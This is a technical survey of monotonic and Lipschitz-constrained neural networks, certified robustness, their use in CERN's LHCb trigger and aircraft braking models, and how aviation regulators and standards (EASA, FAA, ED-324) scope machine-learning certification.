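Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, allow negative weights and restore monotonicity with one extra term. They start with a network g whose slope in each input is never steeper than λ, upwards or downwards. They then choose the inputs that the output must rise with, and compute

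f(x) = g(x) + λ·(sum of the chosen inputs).

The proof that f is monotone takes two lines:

1. If a chosen input rises by h, g falls by at most λh.
2. The added term rises by exactly λh, so f cannot fall.

The proof depends on the weights only through the limit λ. If λ is 1 and noisy training data cause g to fall by 0.7 per unit of input, f still rises by 0.3. If the output should fall as an input rises, engineers can reverse that input's sign first.

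The remaining task is to keep g's slopes within λ. One scheme caps the size of every first-layer weight at λ, so each first-layer node has a slope of at most λ in each input. In later layers, the sizes of the weights entering a node may add up to at most 1, so the node can't be steeper than the steepest node that feeds it. During training, software scales down any weights that break these limits.

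For f to be flat in a chosen input, g must fall at exactly the rate λ, so g often needs the steepest slope it is allowed. ReLUs work poorly here because limiting the network's weights can keep g from reaching that slope. For example, a ReLU network can compute the absolute value of x by adding ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), but the two output weights of 1 add up to 2, which exceeds a limit of 1. Halving the weights satisfies the limit but gives half the right answer. Nolte and colleagues instead use GroupSort, an activation function that sorts its inputs in small groups. Sorting x and −x puts the absolute value of x in one position, so the network can output it with a single weight of 1.

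The limit also has to apply to each input's slope separately. If it applied instead to the square root of the sum of the squared slopes, then with λ = 1 and two chosen inputs, g could fall at a rate of at most 0.71 in both at once. f would then have to rise at a rate of 0.29 or more in at least one of them, even where the right answer is flat in both.

In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) consider architectures with built-in monotonicity too restrictive or complicated. They instead train an ordinary ReLU network with a penalty for slopes in the wrong direction, check it with an exact solver, and retrain with a stronger penalty until the check passes. Nolte and colleagues compared their built-in design with this method. On a dataset about reoffending, their design reached 69.3% accuracy with 37 weights, against 68.8% with 23,112 for Liu's method. It also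 did as well or better on the other datasets. The guarantee did not visibly reduce accuracy on these tasks, perhaps because the assumed directions were mostly right, so that the constraint mainly ruled out errors.

### A particle detector that cannot recover what it discards

Nolte and colleagues developed the design for LHCb, a detector at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Proton collisions produce far more data than the experiment can store, so a system called the trigger selects in real time which data to keep. Discarded events are lost for good, as Delaney, Schulte and colleagues (2023) stress in *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system*.

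Part of the trigger looks for particles containing a beauty quark, which typically travel about a centimetre before they decay. Physicists also hope to find unknown particles that travel further, but they can't put examples of these in the training data. The data do include detector faults that look like extreme events and are labelled as background. In a simplified version of the task with two inputs, an ordinary network trained on such data learned to reject candidates that had travelled especially far. The physicists wanted greater distance to count in a candidate's favour, and monotonicity let them require this.

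The network for decays into two charged particles has four hidden layers of 16 to 64 nodes. Its output must rise with four of its nine inputs. Delaney and colleagues tested it on a simulated type of decay that they had left out of training. It kept more of the far-travelling candidates than an unconstrained network of the same size, and about as many of the rest. Its efficiency still dropped at the largest distances, because the other five inputs can make a candidate look like background. In the two-input version, monotonicity reduced overall efficiency by a few percent.

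LHCb has used the design in its trigger to select data since 2022. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) reports that it outperforms the decision trees used in the previous run, although the two differ in model type as well as in the constraint. The trigger resembles a safety system in that a wrong decision is irreversible and the most important cases may look like nothing in the training data.

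### Locating violations in an existing network

*Formal Monotony Analysis of Neural Networks with Mixed Inputs* (Vidot, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) measures how far an existing network departs from monotonicity. The network estimates an aircraft's braking distance. It has 15 inputs, ten of which describe the condition of the four brakes, and two hidden layers of 30 and 29 ReLUs.

The method puts two copies of the network into one set of equations. For the runway requirement, the copies receive the same speed and weight, but one gets a dry runway and the other a wet one. The analysts divide the input space into pieces and ask an exact solver two questions about each:

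- Does any pair of inputs in this piece violate the requirement? If not, the requirement holds throughout.
- If so, does any pair satisfy it? If not, the requirement fails throughout. Otherwise the piece is mixed.

They then divide the mixed pieces further and repeat. In a toy example from Vidot's thesis, the whole space starts as one mixed piece, so violations could cover anything from 0% to 100% of it. After a division into four, the requirement fails throughout three pieces and the fourth is mixed, which narrows the range to between 75% and 100%. Dividing the fourth piece into four narrows it to between 81% and 94%. The analysis also shows where the violations are, so engineers can have a conventional function take over from the network there.

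Vidot argues against requiring monotonicity everywhere. Enforcing it over the whole input range may make the network less accurate. Certification concerns the safety of the whole aircraft system, which can tolerate a region where the network violates monotonicity if another part of the system compensates. An input for runway condition may also take only two values, dry and wet. The network's output between them is irrelevant, but Nolte and colleagues' construction forces it to rise there too.

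These points favour checking when a network already exists or when the requirement has exceptions. But if the true braking distance always rises with a given input, building monotonicity into the network excludes only wrong answers, provided λ is large enough. It also avoids the need for a second function and a switch, which would both have to be trustworthy. Like contraction, monotonicity doesn't guarantee accuracy.

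In *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*, Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024) expect that future rules may require formal verification of monotonicity for some functions.

### Keeping every layer to slope 1

Limiting g's slope is useful even without the added term, because it restricts how much the output can change when the input is noisy or has been tampered with. Image classifiers are the usual test case. Attackers can often change a classifier's answer by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

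*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on such networks, starts from the fact that the Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. The constant of a layer of weighted sums is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. A ReLU has a constant of 1. The product is usually a poor guide to an ordinary network, since 20 layers that can each double a difference give a limit of about a million. But if every layer has a constant of at most 1, the whole network does too.

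Layers that shrink differences would satisfy this limit too, but 20 layers that each shrink by a tenth leave only 12% of the original difference. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect their input and preserve every distance. They have three ways to get them:

- Add a penalty to the training objective that pushes the weights towards orthogonality. This gets close but guarantees nothing.
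- Compute the weights from unrestricted numbers, as RENs do. One formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix is exp(θ − θᵀ), where θ is any square matrix and exp is the matrix exponential. For a 2 × 2 matrix, θ − θᵀ contains a single free number a, and the result is a rotation by the angle a. Training can change the angle but can't make the layer stretch anything.
- Start with orthogonal weights and make every training step a small rotation, so that the weights stay orthogonal.

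Only the second and third methods give a proof that covers every possible outcome of training.

The approach also rules out some architectures. Attention, the central operation of transformers, multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, so its slope can grow without limit, as the slope of x times x does when x grows. Standard attention therefore has no Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

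### The certified radius

A classifier computes one score per class and chooses the class with the highest score. Its margin is the gap between the top two scores. If the margin is 0.5 and the Lipschitz constant L is 1, these two values determine a minimum distance the input must move before the answer can change.

The two scores have to meet. The cheapest way is for the top score to fall by 0.25 and the runner-up to rise by 0.25. The scores have then moved a distance of √(0.25² + 0.25²), which is about 0.35. Because L is 1, the input must have moved at least as far. In general, closing a margin M takes a movement of M/√2 in the scores, so no change to the input smaller than

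M / (√2·L)

can alter the answer. This distance is the certified radius. Computing it takes a single run of the network, so a deployed system can attach a radius to every answer and treat answers with a small one as doubtful.

A large margin doesn't show that a network is robust unless L is also known. Multiplying all the scores by 10 multiplies both the margin and L by 10, so the radius stays the same. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 on one photograph, but moving the image by only about 0.07 reduced the margin to zero. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same photograph.

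The certificate guarantees only that the label is stable. If the network labels an image of a cat as a dog, the certificate guarantees that it will also label every nearby image as a dog.

It also depends on L being right. A common method of computing the largest stretch approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a radius that is too large. If the true constant is 1.25 and the software computes 1, a margin of 0.5 appears to give a radius of 0.35 instead of the correct 0.28. Brau and colleagues describe a study that found exploitable errors in a well-known certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier approved 98.42% of a set of test images at a radius of 1.58, yet attacks within that distance succeeded on more images than the certifier had left unapproved. A reviewer should therefore check the finished weights with a method that approaches the true value from above.

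### What the guarantee costs in accuracy

Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. The table compares BRONet, a 2025 design, with a newer design that *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled up to 2 billion weights. The radius is 36/255, or about 0.14, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Neither network used extra training images.

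| Dataset | BRONet, ordinary accuracy | BRONet, certified accuracy | LipNeXt, ordinary accuracy | LipNeXt, certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.3% | 40.2% | 57.4% | 44.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 41.2% | 29.0% | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 49.3% | 37.6% | 57.0% | 41.2% |

LipNeXt reached 92.7% ordinary accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with artificially generated training images and twice as many weights. The best unconstrained classifiers exceed 99% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 and reach about 90% on ImageNet, though usually with much larger training sets.

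The limit on L can't fully explain this loss of accuracy. If all the scores of a classifier with a Lipschitz constant of 1,000 are divided by 1,000, its constant becomes 1 and its answers stay the same, but its margins become a thousand times smaller. Accuracy falls when large margins are required as well. In some cases this loss is unavoidable. If two images with different correct labels are 0.2 apart, no classifier can be right about both and stable within 0.14 of each. Photographs of different objects usually differ by much more than that, so such cases probably account for little of the loss.

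Limited expressive power doesn't seem to be the obstacle either. Brau and colleagues cite proofs that some designs can approximate every function with a Lipschitz constant of 1, although the proofs cover only networks with a single output. Nolte and colleagues trained constrained networks to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 perfectly. This takes great flexibility, but it doesn't show how large the networks' margins would be on new images.

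Hu and colleagues argue that earlier networks were too small and too slow to train. In one test on 400 ImageNet classes with a radius of 1, making the network four times as wide raised ordinary accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding generated images to the data also raised certified accuracy, from 73.2% to 79.2% for the same CIFAR-10 network.

These results suggest that scale can bring constrained networks closer to unconstrained ones, but they don't show that it closes the gap between a network's ordinary and certified accuracy. In the widening test, that gap grew from 18 to 22 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 it was 11 points for BRONet and still 11 for the largest LipNeXt with generated images. Some of the gap may be an artefact of the method. As *LiST* (2026) explains, certified accuracy is only a lower limit on true robustness, so an image without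 a certificate may still be stable.

A trade-off between accuracy and robustness also appears at today's scale. When Hu and colleagues trained their largest ImageNet network for a robustness radius of 1 instead of 0.14, its ordinary accuracy fell from 57% to 41%. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) treats the Lipschitz limit as a way to adjust this trade-off, much like the gain limit in the RENs that predicted aircraft vibrations.

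Removing the trade-off with more data may take an impractical amount of compute. Brau and colleagues report that doubling the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. For training methods without certificates, a fitted trend predicts that closing the gap between the current record of 74% and a plateau of about 90% would take roughly 10^30 operations, compared with about 10^21 for the record. Scale has not removed the gap so far, though nobody has shown that it must persist.

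### Whether small changes are a real hazard

A radius of 0.14 is tiny for a photograph. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, it changes each by less than one of the 255 steps of brightness. A single faulty pixel turning from white to black moves the image by 1.7, about twelve times the radius. Fog, glare or a slight turn of the camera can move it much further. Brau and colleagues acknowledge that harmful changes this small rarely occur by chance. For cameras, the guarantee therefore mainly defends against deliberate tampering, and only when the changes are small.

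Bounded sensitivity is a better fit for networks that take a few physical measurements, because instruments have known errors. Suppose a braking-distance network can't change its estimate by more than 20 metres per knot, and the speed sensor is accurate to 2 knots. Sensor error can then shift the estimate by at most 40 metres, which engineers can add to the safety margin. Airbus researchers Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues studied this kind of stability in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (2024). At LHCb, Delaney and colleagues chose the slope limits with the detector's resolution in mind, so that ordinary measurement errors can't change a score much.

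The practical benefit of this is less certain. In *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks*, Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe two more networks, with about 500 weights each, that now identify muons and electrons in the trigger. They used simulated data to compare these with otherwise identical networks that had practically no slope limit. The two kinds performed identically under normal conditions, and small distortions of the detector barely affected either.

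The limit made a difference only under large distortions. When the physicists shifted two muon stations by 20 millimetres in opposite directions, the constrained network found 83% of the muons, compared with 75% for the unconstrained one. They expect much smaller shifts during data taking. They chose the tightest limit that didn't make the networks worse at telling particles apart under normal conditions.

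## Aviation guidance and the models it leaves out

Regulators and standards committees restrict networks by deciding which kinds their guidance covers, whereas engineers who build a network to be contracting or monotone choose that restriction themselves. A company that wants to fly a kind the guidance doesn't cover has no agreed method of showing that it is safe. Aviation guidance usually excludes networks that keep learning in service. It excludes networks with memory much less often, but the two exclusions are easy to confuse because a recurrent network's outputs also depend on what has happened since it was switched on.

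### Early exclusions of recurrent networks

In the 1990s Lloyd's Register, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, asked Aston University in Birmingham to develop a way to assess safety-related systems that contained neural networks. *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems* (Paven, 1996), a one-year master's project, set out the first guidelines. They cover two feed-forward designs: the multilayer perceptron, which is built like the ACAS Xu networks, and the radial basis function network, whose hidden nodes respond to how close an input is to stored points.

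Paven left out recurrent networks because they raise "notoriously difficult problems" that a one-year project had no time for. Its other exclusions included neural controllers, for which stability results existed only in special cases, and models of systems whose behaviour drifts over time. Paven therefore covered feed-forward networks used as models inside a conventional controller, but not those that steered a machine directly. It estimated that 70–80% of applications in process modelling and control still fell within these limits, and listed recurrent networks among the most relevant topics for later work.

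A second thesis titled *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems* (Fischer, 1997) kept the exclusion but argued that the project's findings apply to every kind of network, because all of them learn from data. That is true of advice about noisy or missing data, but less true of whether the data cover the operating conditions. If an input can take ten values, ten examples cover every case for a network without memory, while a network whose output depends on the last five inputs can receive 100,000 different sequences.

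### NASA's narrower focus

In NASA's 2024 recommendations for aircraft, Agogino and colleagues set a similar limit and add more conditions. They focus mainly on static, feed-forward networks trained offline by supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the correct answer. They don't consider unsupervised learning, which uses examples without answers, or reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error.

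These conditions set the scope of the recommendations. They don't prohibit anything, and meeting them doesn't make a network acceptable, since Agogino and colleagues leave open how much evidence is enough for a given level of risk. Much of the evidence they ask for would also make sense for a recurrent network. For example, developers should show that their data are representative and accurate, and that the trained model still performs well after they convert it into a program that runs on the aircraft.

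Some limits on scope have little to do with safety. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) covers only deep convolutional networks that developers don't retrain in operation, and describes them simply as the most popular type.

### The draft industry standard

A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has worked since 2019 on what may become the main industry standard for machine learning in aviation. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983. It would cover crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic systems.

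SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), as presented in slides for an FAA meeting in August 2025, leaves information security and human factors to other work. It limits its first issue to non-adaptive models, supervised learning and components up to design assurance level (DAL) C. The DAL is the rigour that aviation rules demand of a component. It runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor), to E, where a failure has no effect on safety.

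The committee's reasons concern risk rather than memory. Developers must still carry out the usual hazard assessment, and they can't use the standard if that assessment calls for a level above C. The committee describes this cap as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. Allowing only offline supervised learning prevents a model from learning in service and limits how developers can integrate it into a system.

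A first ballot on the draft standard produced about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited more, including from non-members. The committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but the working group's web page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, now lists ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The page also lists a study, due in June 2027, of how reinforcement learning would fit the standard.

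The standard is still a draft, so its treatment of recurrent networks could change. A frozen recurrent network trained on labelled sequences would fall within the scope presented in 2025, because it is non-adaptive and its training is supervised, but it might not meet the detailed objectives.

### European guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with two projects called CoDANN, run jointly with Daedalean, a Swiss flight software company. The first ran from 2019 to 2020 and studied a network that guides landings from camera images. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on the second, which ended in 2021 and studied a network that detects other aircraft.

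The first CoDANN project proposed a development process that later guidance adopted. Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V, down from requirements to design and back up through testing. CoDANN draws it as a W, with extra strokes for collecting data, training the model and evaluating it on held-out data. Developers then convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, since the conversion can change how well it performs.

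Most of the first report's advice applies to any supervised learning method, and most of the second's applies to neural networks in general. Neither project based its approach on banning memory, but the second examined how to combine a network with conventional tracking software. This also keeps memory outside the network, as ACAS Xu does with its previous advisory.

Suppose a network detects an approaching aircraft in 90% of images, and the tracker raises an alert if at least three of the last five images contain a detection. If the misses are independent, the chance that the tracker raises no alert is below 1%. But if glare makes the network miss the aircraft in five images in a row, the tracker raises no alert. Engineers who keep the network simple in this way still need to know how its errors are correlated over time.

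EASA set out its broader expectations in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. That issue covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. It covers supervised learning in depth, includes some initial objectives for unsupervised learning, and postpones reinforcement learning. At first, EASA will accept supervised learning only up to DAL C, and unsupervised learning only at DAL D.

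EASA says it set these caps because industry has little operational experience with the guidance and because there are no accepted ways yet to meet some of the harder objectives. One of these objectives is to provide generalisation bounds, which limit how badly a model could perform on new data. EASA considers the methods for doing this even less mature for unsupervised learning.

Memory also makes this objective harder to meet, although the paper doesn't use memory to set the scope. If a feed-forward network makes no serious errors on 10,000 inputs drawn independently from its operating conditions, engineers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.03%. For a recurrent network, each independent trial is a whole sequence, so if the 10,000 inputs come from 100 flights, engineers can be 95% confident only that serious errors occur on fewer than about 3% of flights.

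The concept paper and the draft industry standard both go no higher than DAL C for aircraft. Air traffic software has its own scale, on which 1 is the most critical level. The draft standard goes up to level 2, which EASA initially excludes.

EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, containing what it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA intends to extend it later to other methods, including reinforcement learning and generative AI.

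A second proposal, which was due in 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation (Aviacionaldia, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (September 2026) described the agency as moving towards such requirements. EASA also plans a third issue of the concept paper with a wider technical scope (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, slides), so the current boundaries are likely to change.

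### "Learned" and "learning" AI in the United States

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. A manufacturer can assess a learned system before release, as it would any other design, but must put any retrained version through safety assurance before it flies.

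This approach fails for a system that keeps learning in use, because nobody can approve every version it might become. The manufacturer would have to show that the learning process always leads to safe behaviour. The FAA warns that a learning system could pick up inaccurate information and get worse, and suggests that such systems may need new regulations, such as repeated certification. The FAA gives this work a low priority. In 2024 it expected learning systems to remain in early research for more than three years, but thought internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years.

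The roadmap does not limit a network's structure or memory. NASA had published its recommendations two months earlier, partly to inform the FAA. They focused on feed-forward networks, but the FAA did not require networks to be feed-forward.

### Which documents exclude memory

None of these documents forbids the use of neural networks with memory in aircraft. The Aston theses exclude recurrent networks, which have such memory, from their guidelines, and NASA's recommendations focus mainly on other networks. The aviation regulators and the standards committee set limits on learning in service, the method of training and the level of risk.

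| Document | Learning in service | Memory inside the network | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paven; Fischer | not among the stated exclusions | excluded | no unsupervised learning |
| Agogino and colleagues | outside the main focus | outside the main focus | supervised learning only |
| ED-324/ARP6983, scope in August 2025 | excluded | no stated limit | supervised learning, up to DAL C |
| EASA concept paper, second issue | excluded for now | no stated limit | up to DAL C, or DAL D if unsupervised |
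| FAA roadmap | left to research | no stated limit | low-risk uses first |

The entry for EASA on learning in service is based on *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for the aerospace companies Leonardo, Airbus and Collins. They report that EASA wants models trained offline, separately from their use on the aircraft, and wants developers to focus their evidence on the resulting fixed model.

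A network with memory can still adapt after its weights are frozen. For example, a frozen recurrent network could correct an altimeter by subtracting a stored offset, which starts at zero and moves 1% of the way at each step towards the current difference between the altimeter and a second sensor. If the second sensor develops a fault and reads 100 feet too low, the offset reaches 63 feet after 100 steps, making the corrected altitude too low by the same amount.

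The FAA's case against learning systems applies only partly to this network. Its program and weights stay the same, so the manufacturer can test and approve it as a single version. But it can still store bad information in service and perform worse as a result. A rule against adaptive weights doesn't address that risk, so the manufacturer would need other evidence, such as a proof that the offset stays within a safe range.

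### The Collins cruise-level adviser

The most concrete American example is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that Collins and the FAA deliberately chose a low-stakes function. It is rated DAL D because it only gives advice, which the pilot can reject. This let both sides work out what evidence to require for a neural network without putting flights at much risk.

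Existing rules didn't settle that question, so they used an issue paper, the FAA's process for agreeing on how a particular project will meet the regulations. Collins began with a white paper that covered:

- the network's design and intended use, including its architecture and the conditions in which it should operate
- the training data, how Collins collected and prepared them, and the training procedure
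- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability

The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance (a way to show that the function satisfies the rules) and recorded it in an approved issue paper. It applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards. The network had to meet the usual standard of rigour even though it was only one software component of a larger system.

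Collins had to disclose the network's architecture, but Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no requirement for a particular structure and don't specify whether the network is feed-forward. The function's advisory role and clear requirements seem to have mattered more. The network's small size may have helped too. Because the network replaces an existing algorithm, Collins could presumably use that algorithm to generate correct answers for comparison.

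The case is therefore little evidence of how the FAA would treat a network with memory. The task probably doesn't need memory, since the best altitude depends mainly on the aircraft's present weight, its route and the weather. An approved issue paper also settles only what a company must show, and the company still has to show it for the finished product. Cofer, who co-wrote this account with two others, works for Collins.

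### Judging the process or the finished model

The FAA has a more general objection to the draft industry standard. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it is concerned that the draft emphasises how developers build a model over how the deployed model performs. In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements and then support with evidence:

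- **Precision:** how closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data.
- **Behaviour:** what the model does, both inside and outside its intended operating conditions.
- **Expected error:** a statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions.
- **Confidence:** a statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is.
- **Sensitivity:** how much the output changes when an input changes slightly.
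- **Data completeness:** whether the data cover all valid inputs.

A network of any structure could have these characteristics, but the structure affects how hard they are to demonstrate. An error in one sensor reading affects one output of a feed-forward network, but in a network that keeps a running total, an error of 0.1 in one reading shifts every later output by 0.1. A sensitivity requirement for a recurrent network therefore has to cover whole sequences, as the gain limit of a REN does. Data completeness is also harder to show, because the data would have to cover the possible histories.

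The committee's slides answer part of the FAA's objection. They describe the approach as performance-based and treat a deployed model as software that is either correct or not. The draft process also includes verifying the trained model and checking that it maintains its performance on the aircraft's hardware.

Regulators usually want catastrophic failures on large airliners to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, so standards for conventional software rely heavily on a disciplined development process.

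But disciplined development is convincing partly because reviewers can trace each requirement to the code that implements it. In its roadmap, the FAA points out that learning breaks this link, since nobody can trace thousands of weights back to requirements. A careful training process can still produce a model with a dangerous error. Researchers trained the ACAS Xu networks on a precise table, for example, and the closed-loop system still steered some aircraft into collisions. The FAA is therefore probably right to want direct evidence about the finished network.

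This dispute affects how much a restricted architecture is worth to an applicant. A proof about a feed-forward network is evidence about the finished model, so it should matter a lot to a regulator that asks for such evidence. Under a standard that mainly covers the development process, an applicant might do nearly the same paperwork for a network that is easy to verify as for one that isn't. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA is exploring formal methods as one acceptable type of evidence.

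### Useful systems outside the limits

Bezzecchi and colleagues want to use machine learning to help helicopters find casualties, detect obstacles and recalculate safe flight paths. Some of these functions could cause a serious accident if they failed. If a hazard assessment put them at DAL A or B, they would fall outside both the draft standard and EASA's initial limits. The committee has not agreed on guidance for those levels.

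The cap is stricter because EASA won't lower the level of a machine-learning component. For example, the designers of a function that needs DAL B might hope to give its network DAL C because conventional software checks the output. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that being part of a larger system doesn't qualify a network for a lower level. If the network remains at B, it is excluded, even though the network and its checking software together might be safer than the system they would replace.

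Some in industry object to singling out neural networks. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* favours judging AI by its role in the system and setting requirements no higher than those for conventional systems of equal risk. An industry speaker quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* similarly argues for verifying a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it uses a neural network.

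The difficulty with this view is that the implementation determines which tests are informative. Engineers judge tests of conventional software partly by whether they exercise every part of the code. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single input exercises every neuron in a network to some degree, so one test can reach 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing. If a network has memory, the tests also have to cover sequences of inputs. Two systems with the same risk can therefore need different evidence, and treating them equally can't mean running the same tests on both.

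Regulators mainly reply that the limits are temporary. EASA says it will revisit them as experience grows, and the FAA wants to move from low-risk functions to more critical ones. That experience can show which evidence is practical to collect and which errors appear in service. But a good record for an altitude adviser provides little evidence about a network that could cause a crash, so approval at DAL A or B will also need better methods of assurance. This is why the FAA is funding research on safety-critical systems alongside its early projects.

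EASA told the committee it was concerned that ED-324 might not be ready in time to support its rulemaking, and the target date has since slipped from June to December 2026. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if Europe and the United States don't agree on a common process, companies will have to certify the same system twice, which could make machine learning too expensive to use. They recommend joint pilot projects and mutual acceptance of results. Until then, they advise companies to develop modular machine-learning components that can meet whichever regulator's requirements are stricter.

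## Fixed computation graphs in airborne software

Engineers train a network with software such as PyTorch or Keras, but the aircraft runs a different program on a different processor. A verifier's proof about the trained network is useful only if the onboard program computes the same function, or one close enough that the proof still holds. The program must also finish on time, because a late turn advisory may not prevent a collision. A fixed computation graph makes it easier to show that the program meets both requirements.

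### From trained model to flight code

In ED-324's W-shaped process, the first V produces a trained and verified model, and the second turns it into flight code. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) describes the machine learning model description (MLMD), the document that connects the two. The MLMD specifies the trained model completely, so programmers or a code generator can produce the flight code from it. It represents the model as an acyclic graph of operators, such as matrix multiplications and ReLUs. It omits anything that matters only during training, such as the learning rate.

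Valot and colleagues draw two main requirements from the draft. The MLMD must unambiguously define every operator and the rules for combining them, and the flight code must preserve that meaning. If it meets both requirements, a project can rely on the evidence from the first V instead of producing all of it again on the aircraft's computer.

The graph also restores some of the traceability that learning removes, because a reviewer can trace each block of code to a node in the graph and each constant to a weight in the description.

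### Why the exchange format is ambiguous

Many image networks contain a pooling layer, which moves a window across the data and keeps the largest number at each position. Take the row 1, 5, 2, 3, 4 and a window that covers two numbers and moves two places at a time. Five is an odd number, so the software has to add padding, a filler value too low to ever be the largest. Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023), in *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, show that Keras and PyTorch do this differently:

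- Keras adds filler only on the right. The windows are (1, 5), (2, 3) and (4, filler), so the result is 5, 3, 4.
- PyTorch adds filler at both ends. The windows are (filler, 1), (5, 2) and (3, 4), so the result is 1, 5, 4.

Both results contain three numbers, so checking their sizes would not reveal the difference. Such mistakes are common. *TorchLean* (2026), which formalises neural networks in the proof language Lean, cites studies that found many real machine-learning bugs involving mismatched shapes, padding conventions and number formats.

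Valot and colleagues base their MLMD on ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a widely supported format for moving models between programs. They find that its operator definitions sometimes lack critical details. ONNX records which number format a model uses but doesn't define what happens when a result doesn't fit. A signed 8-bit integer can hold values from −128 to 127, so 127 + 1 might give 127 or wrap around to −128. ACAS Xu issues the advisory with the lowest score, so wrapping in an 8-bit version could make it choose the worst advisory.

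The ONNX specification also lets the software that runs a model replace the definition of a composite operator with an alternative implementation, usually a faster one. If the file lists a stored weight as an input, the software may let the calling program override that weight, so the model is not really frozen.

The ambiguity affects proofs as well as code. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), who work on a standard language for verification problems, criticise its reliance on ONNX models, whose meaning they call "informal and constantly evolving". If a verifier and a code generator interpret the same file differently, the proof describes a different network from the one on the aircraft.

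Gauffriau and colleagues preferred another format, NNEF, because it is readable text whose meaning is almost fully defined, but they acknowledged that it has a small community and little tool support.

### One operator, from words to checked code

A working group called SONNX (Safe ONNX) is defining a safety-related profile of ONNX, a version with extra restrictions and more exact definitions. According to Critical Software's *Dependable AI*, the group's members include Airbus, Thales and the French research centres ONERA and CEA.

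SONNX's *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a public code repository, applies this approach to a small set of operators. Each operator has a document for human readers and two formal specifications in Why3, a system for writing programs with machine-checked proofs. The abstract specification defines the mathematical result, and the concrete one is a step-by-step program proved to produce it. A tool then converts the concrete specification into C code.

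Sá, Liquito and Caixeiro, in *Formal Safety Verification of ONNX Operators*, a student project, worked in a similar way on several operators. One of them, Clip, is simple enough to follow through every stage:

1. **In words:** Clip limits every number in a tensor to a given range. (A tensor is an array with any number of dimensions.)
2. **In mathematics:** with lower limit a and upper limit b, each output is Y[i] = min(b, max(a, X[i])). Numbers below a become a, numbers above b become b, and the rest stay the same.
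3. **In a form a machine can check:** a and b must be single numbers, the output must have the same shape as the input, and the program may only use memory that belongs to it. If these conditions hold at the start, the formula must hold for every i at the end.

The formula defines the result even when the lower bound a is greater than the upper bound b, which the description in words does not. If someone sets a to 5 and b to 3 by mistake, the formula always gives 3, while the equally natural max(a, min(b, X[i])) always gives 5.

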